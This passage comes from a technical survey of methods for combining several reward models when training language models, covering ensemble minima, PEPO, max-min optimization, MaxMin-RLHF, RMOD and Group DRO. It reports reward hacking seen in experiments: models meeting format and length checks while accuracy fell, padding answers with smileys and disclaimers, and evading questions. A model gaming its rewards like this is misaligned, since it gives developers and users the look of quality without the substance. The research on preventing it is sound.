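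The minimum helped more in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimized somewhat under both the minimum and the variance penalty, though less than under the other rules. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped this without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With reward models of only 7 million parameters and noisy labels, the policy trained on the minimum beat single-model policies 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the policy trained on the mean. Both win rates are uncertain by three or four percentage points.

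Disagreement among the reward models may explain this. With noisy labels, PPO training on the mean increased the variance among the five models about two and a half times, so the language model was drifting towards responses that some of them scored highly and others did not. Training with the variance penalty increased the variance by only about 20%.

These experiments answer the critics only in part. The five reward models differed only in their random seeds and were trained on the same labels, including the flipped ones. Since none was built to be less reliable than the others, the experiments show that the minimum can filter out the individual quirks of models that are about equally good. They provide little evidence about a set in which one model is much worse than the rest and often gives the lowest score.

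In the runs with clean labels, the reward model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize under best-of-n, although others with lower losses did. Held-out loss was thus a poor guide to which model optimization could exploit, even among near-copies. A developer who dropped the model with the highest loss would have discarded one that did not overoptimize.

Shared labels also weaken the guarantee's main condition. Suppose each of five models overrates 30% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same bad response only 0.24% of the time. That is still about 30 of 12,500 bad responses, and best-of-n selects for exactly these, although the smallest of the five overestimates is usually small. If the errors coincide completely, all five overrate the same 3,750 responses and the minimum gives no protection. Wahi makes the same point about panels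 of AI judges, which may share a bias toward long answers or familiar phrases that repeated optimization then exposes.

### Pessimism without a separate reward model

In 2026, researchers extended the approach to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The trained model then implies a reward for each response, namely a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO overoptimizes too. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a remedy called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts, trains a small set of added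 weights on each part, and scores a response by the lowest implied reward:

$$r^-(x, y) = \beta \min_{\ell} \left( \log \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} - \zeta_\ell(x) \right)$$

The term $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is the average log-ratio that member $\ell$ assigns to responses to the same prompt in the other members' data. Subtracting it before taking the minimum gives the members a common zero, which removes the kind of offset that caused the problem in the five-output example.

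Splitting the data makes the members' sampling errors independent. The proof covers an idealized case with a finite list of prompts and responses, in which each member slightly lowers its estimate of how often one response beats another. The chance that every member's estimate is still too high is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of the policy it is compared with, whereas DPO's requires coverage of every policy the model could express.

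The experiments used between two and four members. With three members ($L = 3$), the bound for a single comparison is 42%, and it takes 11 members to bring it below 5%. The proof is therefore a reason to use the design, but it doesn't guarantee the results of these experiments. Adding members also leaves less data for each. For two of the language models, Zephyr and Mistral, two members were enough to prevent overoptimization, and adding more made the results worse.

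PEPO nevertheless performed well. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Under plain DPO this win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while under PEPO it rose and leveled off. At its best epoch PEPO reached 76.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral. The stronger of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

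Sampling exactly from the strict minimum was slow. The system draws a response from one member and keeps it only if the lowest probability any member assigns to it is high enough. As training continued, the members diverged and the system rejected nearly every response, so one evaluation took about 80 hours on a single GPU. The main results therefore come from an approximation that takes the minimum over the members' probabilities for each next word or word fragment, which took a little over an hour on the same hardware. This version omits the centering term, but no member can be the lowest on every option because each member's probabilities add up to one.

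A toy experiment with three possible responses shows the caution that defenders of the minimum want. The best response made up 93% of the data, and PEPO found it even when the starting model gave it almost no probability. Because there is little data on the other two, the ensemble members' estimates for them vary widely, and the lowest estimate is usually low. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the scores of poorly measured responses, and training moves the model away from them.

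Splitting the data doesn't correct errors in the labels. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so if it overrates a certain style, every part of the data will contain the same preference and no member of the ensemble will correct for it.

### The worst reward consistent with a proxy

An ensemble takes its minimum over a handful of trained models, whereas Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take it over every reward that might be the true one. They assume that designers have a single proxy and know its correlation $r$ with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, usually the system before training. They then train the new policy against the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy.

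The worst case has a formula. Put the proxy $P$ and the true reward on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Any reward that fits the assumption is then $rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a part that the proxy doesn't register at all. An adversary who can choose $Z$ will make it as low as possible wherever the new policy has departed from the reference. Training therefore maximizes

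$$r\, G - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

where $G$ is the average proxy score of the new policy and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behavior has moved from the reference. Liu and colleagues prove that this quantity is a lower bound on the true improvement, as long as the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does.

The bound is demanding because it is positive only if $G$ is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the largest proxy gain possible at that distance. This threshold is 44% of the largest gain for a correlation of 0.9 and 92% for a correlation of 0.4. A lower correlation also reduces the weight on the proxy relative to the penalty for moving, from about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.44 at 0.4. An unreliable measure therefore has less influence on training, which is the opposite of what the critics expect from a minimum across objectives. The method has this effect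 because it includes an estimate of reliability, which a minimum over raw scores lacks.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which trains on the proxy and charges for moving away from the reference policy. In four simulated control tasks and one language-model task, the scores were as follows, with the reference policy at zero:

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
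|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy had the better worst case in every task, as expected, since it was trained for that. Its true reward was higher in two tasks and lower in three. The comparison somewhat favors ORPO, because its settings were the ones that gave the best true reward, and developers would not know which those were in practice.

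In the language-model task, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The team also tried averaging five small reward models, following work on ensembles by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues. This raised the score, as measured by the large model, from 15.97 to 16.12. The max-min policy scored 16.32 and ORPO scored 16.51. The team did not test the minimum of the five.

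The results depend heavily on $r$, the guess about the proxy's reliability. In the tomato task, the reference policy scored 5.96 on the original scale. Training with $r = 0.4$ raised the score to 8.24, but training with $r = 0.1$ or $r = 0.9$ lowered it below 0.4.

### When each score measures a different quality

The guarantee does not hold for the assistant, because its correctness, tone and safety models each measure something different. Suppose a dangerous answer deserves 0.8 for correctness, 0.6 for tone and 0.1 for safety. The correctness and tone models score it correctly, but the safety model gives it 0.7. The minimum is then 0.6, although the lowest score the answer deserves is 0.1. In an ensemble whose models all measure the same thing, two accurate models out of three would be more than enough to keep the minimum from exceeding the true score.

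The proof assumes that every score estimates the same $R(y)$. Here each score estimates its own $R_i(y)$, so an accurate score for tone can't compensate for a safety score that is too high. The minimum therefore guards against overrating only if the model that measures the weakest quality doesn't overrate it, or if another model happens to underrate its own quality by a large amount.

When several models score the same quality, their minimum overrates a bad response only if all of them do. If three such models each overrate a bad response 30% of the time, independently, all three do so 2.7% of the time. If each model instead scores a different quality, the other two can't correct an error about the weakest quality, even if they are accurate, so the minimum overrates the response 30% of the time. Optimization makes this worse by favoring responses whose weakest quality was overrated.

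Using an ensemble of reward models for each quality restores the veto. If three safety models score a dangerous answer 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15, the minimum is 0.15, so the inflated 0.7 has no effect.

But taking an outer minimum across the qualities brings back the critics' problem. Suppose an answer deserves 0.7 for both correctness and safety, and five models for each quality scatter around that value, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for correctness and 0.2 for safety. The lowest correctness score will average about 0.64 and the lowest safety score about 0.47. Training will usually work to raise only the safety score, just because the safety models disagree more. It can do so by making answers safer, or by moving to answers on which the five safety models happen to agree. Averaging across the qualities would avoid this bias while keeping the minimum within each one, but a courteous tone could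 then make up for a dangerous answer again.

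## The argument that the lowest-scoring objective should get the most pressure

Many developers who combine several rewards want training to concentrate on the one with the lowest score. They worry that if the rewards are summed, training can raise the total by improving the easy objectives while the hard one gets worse.

### How a sum can hide a failure

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* reports a training run in which this happened within five steps. The run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The training target was the unweighted sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1: one for a correct final answer, one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, and one for stopping before a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total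 rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2.

Under this sum, a wrong answer that follows the format and length rules earns 2 points, while a correct answer that breaks both earns 1. A correct answer that follows both rules earns 3, so the sum still ranks the best response first. But the model learned to satisfy the rules before it learned to solve more problems, and its answers became much shorter. Each group of eight answers then contained few correct ones for GRPO to reinforce. Average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

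Something similar happened when the researchers trained models to answer questions with citations. In one example, the passages supplied with the question contained the answer, Rob Davies. The trained model cited the right document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never named him.

### When each objective stands for a group of people

The argument for prioritizing the lowest score is partly moral when each reward model represents a different group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes its objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should raise the utility of its worst-off member.

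The paper first shows how a single reward model can go against a minority's preferences. Suppose 80% of the labelers choose the shorter of two answers 30% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the shorter answer wins only 42% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to this data will score the longer answer slightly higher, although a fifth of the labelers strongly prefer the shorter one.

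Chakraborty and colleagues call their general version an impossibility result. It compares the reward that group $u$ gets from a language model trained on the pooled preferences with the reward it would get from one trained for that group alone. The gap is at least

$$c \cdot \epsilon \, (1 - \eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $c$ combines constants such as the size of the KL penalty. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not close the gap.

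Their remedy is to learn a reward model for each group. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, the algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. Training then maximizes

$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}[r_u] \; - \; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and runs a PPO update on the policy using that group's reward model. It takes the minimum over group averages, not over single responses.

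In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated labelers with different tastes. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those it gave before training. When trained with a single reward model learned from ten-to-one data, it won only 45 or 46% of comparisons by the smaller group's standards, on all three pairs of groups tested. The max-min version won 56 to 60%, and it also did slightly better than the single-reward version by the larger group's standards.

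However, the max-min reward models had learned from 30 people in each group. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model that also learned from evenly split data, which gave the second group win rates of 52 to 54%. This shrinks the advantage of max-min to between 2 and 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, and each win rate is uncertain by about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that pooling harms a small group, but weaker evidence that the minimum beats a balanced average.

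The even split also leaves out the case that worries the rule's critics, in which one group is much smaller than the other. In a real population divided ten to one, the smaller group's reward model would have a tenth as much data, and the group with the lowest reward might well be the one with the worst reward model. An egalitarian could reply that giving that model less weight would mean ignoring people because nobody had recorded their preferences properly. This reply has some force, but it is a better argument for collecting more data from the group than for putting the most pressure on its current reward model.

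### Choosing the weights while the model writes

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea without retraining the language model. Its method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), builds a response one block at a time. For each block, the language model proposes 16 continuations of 16 tokens (words or word fragments). A separate value function for each objective predicts the score that the finished response would get. RMOD then calculates the worst-case weights and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted prediction.

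The worst-case weights come from a game between the language model and an opponent who sets the weights:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

$V_g$ is the predicted score on objective $g$, and the weights $w_g$ add up to one. For any fixed weights, the best policy is the starting model's distribution reweighted by $e^{\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g}$. Substituting this policy leaves a convex problem in the weights alone, which has only a few variables and is quick to solve approximately. RMOD took about 4.5% longer per token than the same procedure with fixed weights.

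At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same predicted score, and any objective with zero weight scores at least as high. RMOD therefore gives up helpfulness for safety until their predicted scores are equal, which makes sense only if equal scores mean equally good performance. For a dataset with five objectives, Son and colleagues standardize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the starting model's responses. The lowest-scoring objective is then the one with the lowest score relative to the starting model's average on that objective.

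In the experiments, a large $\lambda$ put most of the weight on the lowest objective, and a small one gave results close to those from equal weights. The approximation probably explains this difference, since it starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which are smaller when $\lambda$ is small. In the exact game, the opponent would also put all the weight on the objective with the lowest prediction when $\lambda$ is very small, because the KL term would keep the language model from moving in response.

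GPT-4o rated responses to prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, scoring each quality separately. RMOD's lower rating beat the starting model's lower rating 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. With about a thousand prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the two methods may be equally good by this measure. RMOD had a clearer lead when scored by the reward models that had guided it, beating some other decoding methods by up to 20%. In a test with five objectives, safety scored lowest, and RMOD raised it while equal weights improved the other scores at its expense. RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights with up to ten objectives, though both did worse as the number grew.

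### Rules that ask whether a response is good enough

Other researchers transform each score with a concave function and add up the results. These methods need a reference level below which a gain counts for more.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive their function from a definition of success. They call a response good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of that is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They want the trained model to produce the starting model's responses, reweighted by the probability that each is good. By the formula that RMOD also uses, training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of size $\gamma$ leads, in the ideal case, to

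$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y) \, e^{u(y)/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this matches the goal if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. (Other values of $\gamma$ make the reweighting stronger or weaker.) With several qualities, the goal becomes a response that is good on all of them. If a judge's verdicts on the different qualities of a given response are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

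$$R = \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Both have the same total raw Bradley-Terry score, 4.4 points above the two references. But the first response has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities and the second about 45%, so the transformed sum favors the first by a factor of 1.8. The transform also adds little reward for improving a quality that is already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one.

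The slope of $\log \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the reference would win, which approaches 1 for very bad responses. If one quality is 6 points below its reference and another is 3 points below, they therefore get almost equal shares of the pressure, 51% and 49%. For responses that fail on everything, the rule behaves like a plain sum. It concentrates on the lagging quality only after the others have passed their references.

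Wang and colleagues took the reference from the starting model's responses to each prompt. For helpfulness alone they used the 85th percentile, and for harmlessness alone a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". When they combined the two in reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile, which kept pressure on helpfulness for longer. The choice of reference therefore controls the emphasis on each objective, as a weight would. Because the same reward model scores the response and the reference, subtracting one score from the other removes any offset, even one that varies by prompt.

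In their ablation on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference to training. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the untransformed reward. This supports the critics' point about offsets, since the concave function made results worse until it had a meaningful zero.

Subtracting a reference does not correct the scale. If a third of the tone labels are wrong, as in the earlier example, a true gap of 2.2 points shrinks to 0.55. When answers beat their references by a true gap of 2.2 points on both correctness and tone, tone gets 79% of the pressure. When they lose by the same gap, tone gets 41%. So under this rule, an objective with bad labels gets extra pressure once the answers are good, but not while they are still bad.

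In the experiments, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. It did better even when the model had moved little from its starting point and had hardly begun to hack the rewards, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to requiring answers to be good on both qualities. When applied to each reward separately, the transform also reduced known tricks, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling users to see a therapist. One of their judges was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which might share mistakes with the reward models used in training.

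Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from the Inada conditions in economics. These describe a good that is immensely valuable to someone who has almost none of it and nearly worthless to someone who has plenty. Their function has a threshold $\tau$, a slope $\beta$ below it and a curvature $\gamma$ above it:

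$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r - \tau + 1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1 - \gamma} & r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta (r - \tau) & r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the upper part becomes $\log(r - \tau + 1)$. A grid search gave $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The resulting function is milder than the economic condition it is named after, because its slope below the threshold is a constant 2, whereas that condition requires the slope to rise without limit.

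The team transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged, so they decided in advance which objective would get priority. Harmlessness receives 67% of the pressure when its score is below zero and 33% when its score is 1. Another language model preferred the new model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. The model trained on the plain sum had hacked its rewards badly, adding smileys and long medical disclaimers when it answered questions about food.

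One ablation is hard to explain by pressure alone. Reducing $\beta$ from 2 to 1 lowers the pressure on harmlessness whenever that score is below zero, which should have made the model more helpful. Instead, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model learned to avoid answering. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, which did harm in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A grid search can find a value that works for one reward model, but retraining that model could shift the zero point of its scores.

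Soft maximin functions go further by making the slope steeper as a score falls. The simplest sums $1 - e^{-x}$ over the objectives. It ranks responses in the same order as the soft minimum with $\tau = 1$ and gives the same pressure shares. A variant, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), keeps that formula for negative scores but uses $\log(x+1)$ for positive ones, so that large gains still matter. The table compares the slopes of the four functions, measuring each score from its reference level. The last two columns give the pressure share of the lower of two scores when the same function transforms both.

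| Function | Slope at −3 | Slope at −1 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 3 | Lower share, −3 and −1 | Lower share, −1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 57% | 94% |
| Inada-inspired | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 89% |
| SFELLA | 20 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% | 92% |
| Exponential | 20 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 88% | 98% |

All four functions put most of the pressure on a failing objective when the other is doing well. When both are failing, the log-sigmoid and Inada-inspired functions treat them about equally, and only the soft maximin functions behave much like a minimum. This difference affects how much harm a faulty reward model can do. An offset of −10 in its scores multiplies the exponential slope by about 22,000, but the Inada-inspired slope still can't exceed 2, and the log-sigmoid's reference removes the offset.

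The soft maximin functions assume that zero is a neutral outcome on every objective and most scores lie between about −3 and 3. Multiplying the scores by ten would turn the exponential version into a soft minimum with $\tau = 0.1$, which is much closer to the strict minimum. In small simulated worlds where an agent gathers food, drink and gold, SFELLA agents gave up a little food and drink for a lot of gold when gold became valuable. Agents with an exponential rule mostly ignored the gold. The simulations supplied exact rewards, so they tested how the rules balance objectives, not how well they work when the measurements are bad.

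### Weights that follow the course of training

The researchers who recorded the failure on mathematics problems proposed a remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP). It keeps the weighted sum but recalculates the weights during training from three signals. For each reward $i$, AMRP tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means, the signals are

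$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

where softplus$(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is a smooth function that is always positive, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the other constants set the strength of each signal. $S_i$ is large when a reward lags behind the others, $V_i$ when it varies a lot between responses, and $P_i$ when it has stopped rising or is falling. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of its three signals.

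Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, format and length both average 0.94, and none of the three is changing. Training with fixed weights had reached roughly these averages by step 40. With the settings used for mathematics, the shortfall signal alone would give accuracy 87% of the weight. Adding the volatility signal would raise this to 96%, because a reward that is usually 0 and occasionally 1 has a large spread relative to its mean.

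These are the average scores on the test problems, in percent:

| Weighting | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight on lower rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| More weight on fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP ended 23 points above the fixed weights on accuracy. It gained about 5 points over the model before training, and most of the gap came from the fixed weights lowering accuracy. AMRP's format and length scores were well below those under fixed weights, partly because hard problems need long solutions, which sometimes hit the length limit before the model had closed its tags.

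The third row is the most direct test of whether the lowest score should get the most pressure, and it gives the idea little support. Weighting by reward level recovered only a third of the accuracy lost under fixed weights, and it did worse than the rule in the next row, which favors whatever is already improving. AMRP reached 57.0% without its shortfall signal, about the same as without either of the other two signals. A low score therefore seems to be a poor signal by itself but useful in combination with others, at least on this task. Weighting by level did better on question answering with citations, where it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's correctness from 37.4% under fixed weights to 53.1%, compared with 65.7% for AMRP.

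The size of the original failure also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, equal fixed weights gave 54.3% accuracy on the mathematics problems and AMRP gave 57.8%. With a version of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately before adding them, the figures were 52.5% and 57.2%. Most of the results come from single runs, and 60.7% was the best of the 12 settings the researchers tried. The others ranged from 54.5% to 59.1%, and two were below the model's accuracy before training.

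### When the lowest score is the hardest to fake

In the mathematics experiment, accuracy was the lowest-scoring reward and also the best measure of what the developers wanted. The accuracy reward compares the final answer with the correct one, exactly or by symbolic algebra, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The format and length checks are exact too, so none of the three rewards was noisy, but a model can pass those two checks without doing any mathematics. Accuracy was low because the problems were hard, so the extra pressure went to the most trustworthy reward. This is a counterexample to the claim that the lowest score always comes from the worst measurement.

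This pattern may also be common. Training quickly raises scores that are easy to game, so the objective left at the bottom may be the one that can't be gamed. But an unresponsive reward model would also stay at the bottom, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

AMRP's volatility signal could make matters worse in the second case. With an exact check, a large spread in scores means the model being trained succeeds on some problems and fails on others, which is where it has the most to learn. With a learned reward model, the spread also includes measurement noise. If two learned reward models both average 0.5, and noise raises one's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.3, its share of the weight rises from 50% to 57%. Methods that estimate reliability would instead give the noisier reward model less weight.

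None of these studies tested how the pressure shifts when one objective's reward model is made worse than another's. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the size of the groups, but only when training the single reward model. Wang and colleagues used two reward models of the same size, trained on similar amounts of data, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues built both of theirs the same way. Son and colleagues used existing reward models unchanged. AMRP's one experiment with learned reward scores used three outputs of a single model, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose together. AMRP improved their average by only about half a point over fixed weights, and the same model graded the results, so any exploitation of its errors would have counted as progress.

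## Whether poor measurement makes an objective score low

The case against the minimum rule depends on the assumption that poor measurement lowers a score. Researchers have tested something similar with classifiers by giving one group of examples bad labels, then training on whichever group had the highest loss.

### Training on the group with the highest loss

The usual method is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted it to large neural networks. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Most of the waterbirds appear on water, so a classifier can do well on average by relying on the background. It then fails on waterbirds on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Group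 DRO chooses the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and all the weights start equal. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the classifier on the weighted losses. With a step size of $\eta$ and a current loss of $\ell_g$ for group $g$, the new weights are

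$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

Small differences compound under this rule if they persist. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 0.1 above the other's. After 5,000 steps, the group with the higher loss has 148 times the weight of the other. If the two groups keep alternating in which has the higher loss, the changes in weight mostly cancel.

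Group DRO works well with clean labels. On Waterbirds it raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. These gains required strong regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Without it, the networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the method had little difference between groups to correct.

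Regularization also affects whether wrong labels raise a group's training loss. A network that can memorize wrong labels will have a low training loss even on a noisy group. The noisy group will have a higher loss than the others only if the network can't memorize its wrong labels, which is also when Group DRO is useful.

### Why wrong labels raise a group's loss for good

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain the problem using the squared loss. Write $h(X)$ for the prediction on an example with features $X$, $Y$ for its label, and $h_0(X)$ for the average label of all examples with those features. The loss on group $g$ then has two parts:

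$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[(h(X) - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_g\big[(h(X) - h_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_g\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first part of the loss shrinks as the predictions improve. The second is the scatter of the labels, which no classifier can reduce. When there is only one group, the scatter doesn't affect which classifier has the lowest loss, because it adds the same amount to every classifier's loss. But it differs between groups, so it can determine which group has the highest loss. Averaging over more examples gives a more precise estimate of the scatter but doesn't remove it.

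The cross-entropy loss, which is more common in classification, also has a floor. Suppose 20% of a group's labels are wrong at random. The best possible classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.8, and its average loss is

$$-(0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

A clean group's loss can fall to zero. It will exceed 0.50 only if the classifier typically gives the right answer a probability below 61%, which is not much better than a coin toss. Otherwise the noisy group has the highest loss throughout training, even when the classifier has learned all it can from the labels.

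### Experiments with noisy labels

The most direct test is in *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021). They trained a linear classifier on three groups with 450, 450 and 100 examples, and flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group. The loss on that group stayed higher than on the others, and Group DRO ended up training only on it. The 550 clean examples it left out included the small group that a worst-case method should protect.

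Piratla and colleagues compared this with their own method, common gradient descent (CGD). At each step, CGD favors the group whose gradient would most reduce the average loss across all groups. This is the group $j$ with the largest $\sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss. CGD did not concentrate on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Group DRO. Across six runs, the variance of the learned parameters was 0.32 for CGD and 1.88 for Group DRO.

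Some of the difference in loss may reflect lower confidence instead of wrong answers, because training on labels that are wrong 20% of the time teaches a classifier to be about 80% sure. But accuracy also dropped when the team repeated the experiment with a deep network and images of handwritten digits. Group DRO classified 85.9% of the worst group correctly and CGD 88.8%, with a standard deviation of about one point. The main tables compare only these two methods, so they don't show whether plain averaging would have beaten Group DRO.

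On real datasets without added noise, Group DRO did worse than plain averaging in four of five evaluations. The differences were mostly small, and noisy groups are only one possible cause. In the fifth evaluation, on detecting toxic comments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%.

Noise can cause trouble even when it affects more than one group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that wrong labels can badly damage many of the methods meant to protect small groups, including methods that are given each example's group label. The paper also studies noise concentrated in minority groups, where even a method designed to correct wrong labels became substantially less accurate.

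Other methods don't use group labels and instead give extra weight to individual examples with high losses. CVaR DRO trains on a fixed fraction of the examples with the highest losses. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first classifier got wrong. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tests both with random label noise, on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrity faces. On clean Waterbirds labels, JTT matched the paper's method, with about 86% accuracy on the worst group. With noisy labels, JTT and CVaR DRO fell well behind the paper's method. In a synthetic example, JTT gave most of its extra weight to the mislabeled points, and the classifier memorized them.

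*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* addresses this by letting a small network assign the weights using only simple features, such as the background. Randomly mislabeled examples have no simple feature in common, so the network can't single them out. This wouldn't help with the assistant from the earlier examples, because its noisy scores all come from the tone model, which is a very simple feature for them to share. The paper acknowledges that its method could still memorize noise if the restricted network can separate the mislabeled points from the rest.

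Scattered noise may also be less harmful than these results suggest. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which 10% or 20% of the labels were randomly made wrong. Giving extra weight to high-loss examples still worked better than giving it to random ones. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabeled examples vary erratically between passes through the data, whereas rare groups have consistently high losses. If that is right, noise is most dangerous when it affects a whole group, because that group's loss is then consistently high too.

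Some methods for handling mislabeled data do the opposite of Group DRO. The method in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) lowers the weight of high-loss examples, on the grounds that their labels are more likely to be wrong. A high loss can mean that the classifier needs more training or that the labels are bad, and the size of the loss isn't enough to tell which.

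### Worst regret instead of worst loss

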